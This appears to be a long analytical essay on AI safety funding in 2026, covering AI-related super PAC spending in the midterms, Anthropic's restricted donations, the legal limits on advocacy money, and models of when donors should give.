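As of February, Leading the Future planned to spend $125m in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). It ended up spending at least $54m, while Public First says it spent more than $63m, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Together the two groups spent about $117m.

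Other totals differ because they measure different things. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that puts AI super PACs' spending on House and Senate seats at $79m. The $117m probably also includes other advocacy and state races, such as the Florida governor's election, on which Leading the Future spent $2m. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) gives over $180m, but this is what AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups, whether or not the groups had spent it.

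Political pledges, like charitable ones, can go unpaid. Leading the Future said it had $140m committed, but its reported spending plus the roughly $20m it had left after the election comes to only about $75m, though some spending may be missing from that sum. Brockman, who had already given $25m in 2026, backed out of giving another $25m after OpenAI employees objected.

#### Anthropic's $40m

In February, Anthropic gave $20m to Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) at the centre of the Public First network (Anthropic, 2026). Bloomberg and many other outlets reported that the money would support candidates, but Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* later revealed that Anthropic had ruled this out. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions.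 In July, it announced another $20m with the same restriction (Anthropic, 2026).

The restricted money can still indirectly help Public First Action spend on elections. A 501(c)(4) can't make election work its primary activity, which people usually take to mean that election work must stay under half of its spending. For example, a group with $60m of unrestricted money can spend almost $30m on elections. If it then receives $40m for education alone, its budget rises to $100m, and it can spend almost $50m of its unrestricted money on elections.

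Education can also come close to campaigning. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and telling viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Transformer explains that the advertisement doesn't necessarily count as political activity, because it doesn't directly tell people how to vote.

#### Gifts from employees

Federal law caps what one person can give directly to a candidate at $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across a primary and a general election (Federal Election Commission, *Contribution limits for 2025-2026*, 2025).

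Transformer found in the agency's records that Anthropic employees had made 302 such gifts, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026. Donors gave an average of $12,500 each, so only about 70 people gave. OpenAI employees had given over $300,000, and many of the largest donors among them seemed to work in areas related to AI safety.

These are small sums, but campaigns value them more than super PAC money, because the candidate can spend them on staff, events or whatever else the campaign needs. A super PAC cannot coordinate with the campaign, and a clumsy advertisement can hurt the candidate it supports.

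The cap also makes how much a candidate can raise in direct gifts depend on the number of donors rather than their wealth. A billionaire founder can give a candidate no more than a junior engineer can. To raise $7m this way, a candidate needs at least a thousand donors, even if each gives the maximum.

### Limits that more money doesn't remove

#### Timing

A campaign can't use money that arrives after the vote, whereas a laboratory can usually run the same experiment if its grant comes six months late. Anthropic's shares began trading 16 days after the midterms, and the next congressional elections are in November 2028. Only two sets of congressional elections fall in the five years from 2027 to 2031.

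Much of the spending also has to come early in the election cycle, because many districts are so safe for one party that the primary effectively decides who wins. About 74% of what the two networks spent on federal candidates went to primaries, according to a CNBC count cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

Bills give advocacy groups less time to act. When a committee starts negotiating over a bill, a group needs people who already know the members and the text, because it is too late to start recruiting them.

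#### Experienced staff

A good AI lobbyist has to understand both AI and Congress, and needs the trust of legislators in at least one party. No public count of such people exists, but they must be rare, since AI safety became a serious subject in Congress only a few years ago. Transformer says a significant part of super PAC money goes to high salaries. More money may therefore raise the salaries of experienced staff before it increases their number.

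Some of the most experienced people in AI policy will soon be in Congress. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who were behind two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's support. They will make it easier for advocacy groups to be heard there, but they can't work for those groups.

#### Controversy

Some donors have worried about their reputations. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the only named Democratic funder of Leading the Future's super PAC, distanced himself from it in October and said he wouldn't give again. A foundation that likes an advocacy group's research may refuse to fund the group because of its campaigns. The Survival and Flourishing Fund similarly withdrew its recommendation over public statements.

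Visible political spending can also harm the candidate it supports. Opponents of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who helped write the state's main AI safety law, accused him of being beholden to billionaires because Public First supported him. This problem could grow as Anthropic's shareholders become richer, since voters may see even money for stricter regulation as AI industry money.

Public hostility to AI had changed the networks' behaviour by the autumn. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed election records shortly before the vote and found that the networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. They had spent $50.7m on primaries, including $21.3m for or against Bores.

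#### Opponents who respond

The standard formula for diminishing returns assumes that nobody is trying to undo a donor's work. This assumption is reasonable for technical research but often false for policy.

Suppose a campaign's influence depends on its share of the money in a race. One side spends $15m and the other $8m, so the first side has 65%. If the first side adds $5m and its opponents do nothing, its share rises to 71%. If the opponents respond by adding $5m too, its share falls to 61%, and it would have done better to keep the money.

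These starting amounts are close to the actual spending in Bores's June primary. Public First spent about $15m to support him, and Leading the Future spent more than $8m against him. He lost 39% to 35%. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the defeat set the field back less than one might expect from the amounts spent.

The race also led safety-side donors to give more. Public First Action had raised over $80m by the end of June, including $20m in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organisers attributed the surge to anger at the money spent against candidates who favour regulation. They had an interest in saying so, but the timing fits. Leading the Future won the primary, but it may also have helped Public First Action raise more money.

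The two sides also don't need equal amounts of money. NDTV Profit points out that a bill has to pass the House and the Senate and avoid a veto, so a determined opponent can stop or weaken one much more easily than its supporters can pass it. Leading the Future's spokesman stresses that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, which makes a national safety law expensive to win. But Leading the Future's allies also need 60 votes to get Congress to override state AI laws, and that benefits safety groups.

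### Are advocacy groups short of money?

Given the tax rules, AI safety charities should be able to raise money much more easily than advocacy groups. The available figures only partly support this. Public First Action's $80m and Anthropic's second gift total just over $100m, or about 5% of what Manifund expects donors to spend on AI safety in 2026. Anthropic's $40m can't be spent on elections, and when Transformer reported the restriction on the first gift, Public First's super PACs had disclosed only $3.48m of spending. Transformer wrote that candidates who favoured safeguards might be outspent by even more than people expected.

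By November, Public First had outspent Leading the Future, though its opponents still had $20m in the bank. Advocacy groups weren't short of money for that year's elections in the way Transformer had feared. But their income was unpredictable, and much of it depended on donors becoming angry about one race. Leading the Future could also quickly overtake Public First, because its donors can afford to give far more. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166m on the same elections.

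We can't tell from the results whether more money would have helped. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First supported won, compared with 41 of the 48 Leading the Future supported, and two of Leading the Future's races are still undecided. But Leading the Future gave heavily to candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. The candidate it spent the most supporting in a competitive general election, the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, lost.

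None of these figures measures how much money advocacy groups have for lobbying between elections. A group could be well funded in an election year and still unable to pay enough lobbyists the next spring. The claim of a shortage is more plausible for this kind of lobbying, because donors get no tax deduction for these gifts and have no election to anger them into giving, but the evidence is poor.

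The law lets charitable money fund plenty of policy research, which is one reason to think the tax rules don't matter much. The charity in the earlier calculation can spend $9.35m of its $10m on research, briefings and work with government agencies without reaching its lobbying limit. And if a foundation takes over research costs that an advocacy group was paying from unrestricted gifts, the group can spend those gifts on lobbying instead.

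But this substitution stops once foundations pay for all of the group's research. Research also does little to change legislation unless someone takes it to legislators and asks them to act. If the field already has several good proposals for inspecting AI companies, another one is probably worth less than a lobbyist who can win votes for the best one. Although policy groups can legally spend charitable money, the reply doesn't show that they can keep spending it well.

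### Technical and policy work compared

| | Technical research | Policy and advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable money | Can pay for all of it | Can pay for research and education, a little lobbying and no election work |
| Legal caps | No cap on spending | $1m of lobbying a year for each charity using the 501(h) test; $3,500 per election for each gift to a candidate |
| Scarcest people | Research leaders and grantmakers | Experienced lobbyists and policy staff whom legislators trust |
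| What money can buy besides staff time | Computing power | Advertising |
| Timing | Most projects can start in any year | Elections and bills have deadlines |
| Opponents | Few | At least $54m from Leading the Future in the 2026 elections |
| Effect of publicity | Usually small | Can put off donors and hurt candidates |

These differences mean that the same pledge can make technical work much less neglected than policy work. In the earlier invented example, a field expected to spend $2bn over five years, a founder's pledge was likely to bring $3bn, and organisations could use half of that $3bn in time.

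Suppose the field's $2bn consists of $1.5bn for technical work and $0.5bn for policy. The founder prefers technical research, so it gets $2.4bn of the $3bn and policy gets $0.6bn. Technical organisations can use 56% of their money in time, but policy organisations can use only 25%:

| | Spending without the pledge | Useful work added | Fall in the value of a dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | $1.5bn | $1.35bn | 47% |
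| Policy | $0.5bn | $0.15bn | 23% |
| Whole field | $2bn | $1.5bn | 43% |

If a dollar did equal good in both kinds of work before the pledge, a dollar for policy now does about 46% more good than one for technical research. The falls shrink to 36% and 20% if the calculation allows for the 40% chance that the founder gives nothing.

However, a donor with charitable money faces the same rules and shortages as the founder. Suppose $0.4bn of the policy budget pays for research and education and $0.1bn for lobbying and elections, and the whole $0.15bn goes to research and education. A dollar for research and education then loses 27% of its value, while a dollar for lobbying and elections loses nothing. Only a donor who still has money outside her foundation or donor-advised fund can give much to lobbying and elections.

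## Whether donors should spend early when more money is expected

Donors with cash on hand must decide when to give as well as what to fund. In December 2025, almost a year before Anthropic listed, Jeff Kaufman argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that people with an effective altruist outlook should give sooner than usual. He normally gives away half his income, and that year he was thinking of drawing on his savings to give more.

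In Kaufman's example, other donors will give a charity $1m this year and $10m next year. If returns are logarithmic within each year, a donor who planned to give $100,000 in each year would do almost nine times as much good with the second $100,000 by giving it this year too. Kaufman runs the NAO, a project to detect new pandemics early, and has found that programmes take time to grow. He therefore expected the work he cares about to be limited more by capacity than by money once the new donors arrived.

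He said he could be wrong if Anthropic failed, if its listing took a long time, or if its employees wanted to fund other things. The listing came sooner than June 2027, the median date on the prediction market he cited. The valuation people were discussing when he wrote, $300bn, was a fifth of what Anthropic was worth when it listed. It is still unclear what the employees will fund.

### Why the year of a gift matters

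Diminishing returns alone don't justify giving early. If progress depends only on the total that a field spends over five years, a dollar does the same good in any of those years, and a donor might as well invest it first. Kaufman's argument holds only if returns diminish within each year.

Whether money expected later lowers the value of spending now depends on why returns diminish. One reason is that people tackle the most important problems first, so the thousandth researcher does less good than the tenth even if both are equally able. A problem solved this year also doesn't need solving next year, so money expected later lowers the value of this kind of work today.

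The other reason is that funders support the most capable people and organisations first, and later grants go to weaker ones. If nobody pays a capable researcher to work on AI safety in 2027, she will take another job, and a donor with plenty of money in 2029 can't recover that year of work. This is a good reason to give early only if capable people lack funding now, and people in the field disagree about how common that is.

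### Spending a dollar or investing it

Suppose a field spends S this year and will spend g times as much in a later year. A donor can spend $1 now or invest it at a total return of r and spend it then. With logarithmic returns within each year:

- Value of spending now = k ÷ S
- Value of waiting = k × (1 + r) ÷ (g × S)

Waiting is better only if the donor's investments grow by a larger factor than the field's spending (1 + r > g). If the field's spending triples, the investments have to more than triple. With square-root returns to spending, which may suit a young field better, 1 + r only has to exceed √g, so an investment return of just over 73% would be enough.

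The best-known case for waiting is that AI investments could grow enormously. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson suggest that a donor who expects AI to transform the economy should plausibly expect returns of 10 to 100 times. They think the market hasn't priced this in. They also argue that donors should spend most of their money during, rather than before, an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI systems improve AI.

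Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that future donors already own AI shares, so their fortunes will grow as fast as the money a donor saves now. In its example, a donor could give $1bn now and provide half of this year's philanthropic funding. If she waits until her money has grown tenfold, she will have $10bn, but the $100bn a year that other donors might eventually give will have grown to $1tn, so her share will be about 1%. Manifund reports that MacAskill's draft had a large donor giving about 5% of her current budget by the end of 2029, whereas Manifund recommends 30–50%. Spread evenly from August 2026, these come to about 1.5% and 9–15% a year.

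The low and high cases for Anthropic's money allow a rough test of whether donors should give early to AI safety. The field spends about $1.85bn in 2026. Anthropic's donors would add an average of $0.2bn a year in the low case, making g about 1.1, and $9.3bn a year in the high case, making g about 6. The table compares giving now with waiting three years, either in ordinary shares that earn 5% a year after inflation or in AI shares that rise tenfold from Anthropic's price on 3 December.

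| Investment | How Anthropic's donors behave | 1 + r | g | Value of waiting, if giving now is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | Low case | 1.16 | 1.1 | 1.04 |
| Ordinary shares | High case | 1.16 | 6 | 0.19 |
| AI shares, up tenfold | As in the low case | 10 | 4 | 2.4 |
| AI shares, up tenfold | As in the high case | 10 | 51 | 0.19 |

In the last two rows, the tenfold rise also applies to Anthropic's donors. Waiting is still better if few of them keep their pledges and their donations to AI safety are small, because a donor who waits then gets the high return without much competition. So even donors who agree with MacAskill about returns need to consider what Anthropic's donors will do. The figure of 51 is unrealistic as a forecast, since it implies spending over $90bn a year, which AI safety organisations could not use well.

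If the two cases for ordinary shares are equally likely, a dollar saved is worth about 62 cents given now. The calculation leaves out the risk that the money will come too late. In the first row, where waiting is 4% better, a 2% yearly chance that safety work stops being useful would reverse the result.

### Patient and impatient funders

The comparison above treats the later money as fixed, but funders also react to one another. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models two funders who care about the same public good, which benefits both of them whoever pays for it. Each has a fixed budget and decides only when to spend it. They differ only in their discount rate, the yearly rate at which they count later benefits for less. Each funder maximises

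∫ e^(−δt) × u(x₁ + x₂) dt

where δ is the funder's own discount rate, x₁ and x₂ are what the two funders spend at time t, and u is a function with diminishing returns. The integral runs over all future time.

A funder acting alone should spend a constant share of her remaining assets each year:

α = (rγ − r + δ) ÷ γ

The yearly return on investments is r, and γ measures how fast the value of extra spending falls as spending grows. With logarithmic returns to spending, γ is 1 and the formula reduces to α = δ. A funder with a 2% discount rate then spends 2% of her money a year, whether her investments earn 5% or 15%. A higher investment return makes waiting more rewarding, but it also gives her more money later, so an extra dollar will do less good then, and the two effects cancel. With square-root returns to spending, a 2% discount rate and a 5% investment return, there is no best schedule,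 because she could always do better by spending more slowly.

With two funders, even a small difference in patience leads to very different behaviour. In the simplest equilibrium, the patient funder spends nothing until the impatient one has run out of money. The impatient funder knows this, so she spends faster than she would alone and leaves the patient one to fund the later years. The table applies Trammell's formulas to an impatient funder with a 10% discount rate and a patient one with 2%, assuming logarithmic returns.

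| The impatient funder's situation | Her initial yearly spending | When she runs out |
|---|---|---|
| No other funder | 10% of her budget | Never |
| A patient funder with the same budget | 14% | After 12 years |
| A patient funder with ten times her budget | 55% | After 2 years |

The last row resembles the situation of a small AI safety donor waiting for the Anthropic fortunes, and it supports Kaufman's advice. But Trammell notes that impatient funders may doubt that the patient funder's money will ever appear. An impatient funder who expects nothing from the patient one goes back to spending 10% a year.

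His model can also justify slow payouts by foundations and donor-advised funds, since a patient funder may be waiting while others spend more than it thinks wise. He finds that for a patient funder with a tiny share of the money, a legal minimum payout can be almost as bad as losing the whole budget. This defence is weaker for the largest foundations. With the same discount rates, a patient funder with a hundred times the impatient one's budget should wait less than three months and then spend 2% a year. The OpenAI Foundation approves grants at about a fifth of that rate.

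The model fits AI safety imperfectly because it has no deadline, its investments carry no risk, and each funder knows what the other wants. Much of the Anthropic money will also be late because its owners can't sell their shares yet, not because they are patient. If the model adds a 20% yearly chance that AI arrives and ends the usefulness of both funders' spending, two funders with equal budgets switch over after little more than two years instead of 12.

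### A model built for AI safety

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) includes that deadline. It models a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and wants to maximise the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, turns out well.

The funder can spend money on research or on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Both have steeply diminishing returns. Doubling a year's spending produces 23% more new research or 15% more new influence. Influence also loses half its value in just under three years and becomes more expensive as others compete for it. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. As preparedness increases, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The model averages this chance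 over the possible dates of AGI, with a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

These are the average yearly spending rates they recommended for 2022–2030, as a share of the funder's capital. Ranges appear where the article gives more than one figure.

| How hard it is to make AGI safe | Even chance of AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
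| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer thought funders were then spending at most 3% of their money a year. In the medium case, the best spending schedule did 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year if AGI was likely by 2030, and 15% better if it was likely by 2040. In the hard case with AGI around 2050, the gain was under 2%.

When Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best constant spending rate was only 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples, and this version let the funder save money for a final burst of spending once AGI was clearly close, which lowers the rate before then. The headline range of 5–35% therefore looks too confident. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, sometimes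 no longer. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought the 2% discount rate was far too high if it covered only dangers other than AI.

Several of the model's inputs are now out of date. It starts with $4bn, about an eighth of the $32.3bn that Cook and Corlouer thought the effective altruism movement held. More than half of the $32.3bn was Bankman-Fried's, and they published 18 days before FTX filed for bankruptcy. About an eighth of the rest would have been $1.9bn. They also assumed that capital would grow steadily, by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. Instead, Open Philanthropy's assets fell by almost half in 2022, and the AI fortunes arrived several years later in a few huge lumps. Funders also have less time to prepare. One who expected AGI in 2030 had more than seven years in October 2022, but has little more than three now.

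In the model, a funder with less money or slower growth should spend a smaller share, so the loss of FTX was a reason to spend more slowly and the AI fortunes are a reason to spend faster. A funder should usually also spend faster when the deadline is nearer. Cook (2022) estimated in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* that a funder who had been nearly certain of medium timelines, then became convinced of short ones and changed her plans accordingly, would do 40% more good. Coefficient Giving's rapid increase in AI grants this year is at least in the direction the model recommends.

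Cook and Corlouer's model has only one funder, so it can't show whether a small donor should give before the large ones do. They acknowledge that it handles the arrival of rich new donors poorly, though after preliminary experiments they doubted that adding them would change the results much. They also hold the returns to spending constant, so their funder can't use early grants to prepare the field for bigger ones.

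### If the money doesn't come, or the early grants are poor

Estimates of future AI giving are very uncertain. Asterisk quotes a critic of large-scale philanthropy who thinks the estimates could be radically too high or too low.

If the new money fails to appear (the low case), an early donor gives up only the 4% advantage of waiting, whereas in the high case her gift does about five times as much good as it would have done later. The bigger danger is a crash that also hurts existing funders, as happened in 2022. If falling AI shares halved the field's spending, a dollar kept in cash would do twice as much good as it does today. If the low and high cases are otherwise equally likely, a donor should hold cash only if she thinks the chance of such a crash is above about 32%. Even below that, some donors could usefully keep a reserve in assets that don't depend on AI.

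Giving early can also mean giving carelessly. If a saved dollar is worth 62 cents, as estimated, giving early is still better than waiting to choose carefully unless rushing reduces the good done per dollar by more than 38%. A donor who already knows a good team can easily stay within that limit, but one choosing among unfamiliar groups may not. Some bad grants also do harm, for instance by paying for a campaign that turns politicians against AI safety.

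There is little evidence about how the cost of reducing AI risk changes over time. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* favours investing and giving later, but acknowledges that there is no simple model or empirical finding about this for existential risk.

### Early grants that prepare for later money

MacAskill and his critics both support early grants that help donors give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. According to Manifund, MacAskill thinks these grants will often be the best options. Manifund thinks most ordinary grants also help in this way to some extent.

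The low and high cases for Anthropic's money show how much the value of such grants depends on what the new donors give. Suppose $9.25bn would be spent on AI safety over five years without Anthropic's donors, and organisations can use half of whatever those donors offer. One donor spends $10m on research that could happen in any of those years. Another spends $10m on recruiting grantmakers and research leaders, which raises the usable share of the new money from 50% to 50.1%. The table gives each grant's value relative to what the same money would buy if no new donors were coming.

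| Money Anthropic's donors offer | $10m of research | $10m of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| $1bn (low case) | $9.5m | $0.9m |
| $47bn (high case) | $2.8m | $13m |

Preparation is worth a tenth as much as research in the low case and almost five times as much in the high case, because there even a 0.1-point increase in the usable share allows another $47m to be spent. That increase is a made-up figure, but it isn't unreasonably large if, as Muehlhauser expects, one new grantmaker can direct more than $30m in the first year.

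Some advocates of early giving want individual donors to concentrate on work that large funders are slow or unwilling to support. A large foundation can expand a successful group from five people to fifty, but only if someone has already funded the original five. Individuals with no stake in AI companies can also fund those companies' critics and pay for lobbying. These grants are risky, and many of the new organisations will fail, but large funders can learn from the failures before they have billions to spend.

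Donors whose money is locked up can sometimes trade with donors who have cash. For example, someone who planned to give $100,000 to malaria nets could give it to an AI safety group this year, while an Anthropic employee promises to give at least as much to malaria nets once she can sell her shares. Both gain if early money matters more for AI safety than for malaria nets. The malaria donor might reasonably ask for more than $100,000 in return, because the employee could break her promise or Anthropic's shares could collapse.

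Donors should wait to fund some work. On MacAskill's argument, if AI systems become much better and cheaper at research, a donor who wants to pay for automated experiments may get far more for her money in 2029 than in 2027. But she will still need trained people to direct the work. Manifund also objects to leaving too much of the spending until AI can replace human workers, because handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems then looks a lot like letting AI take over.
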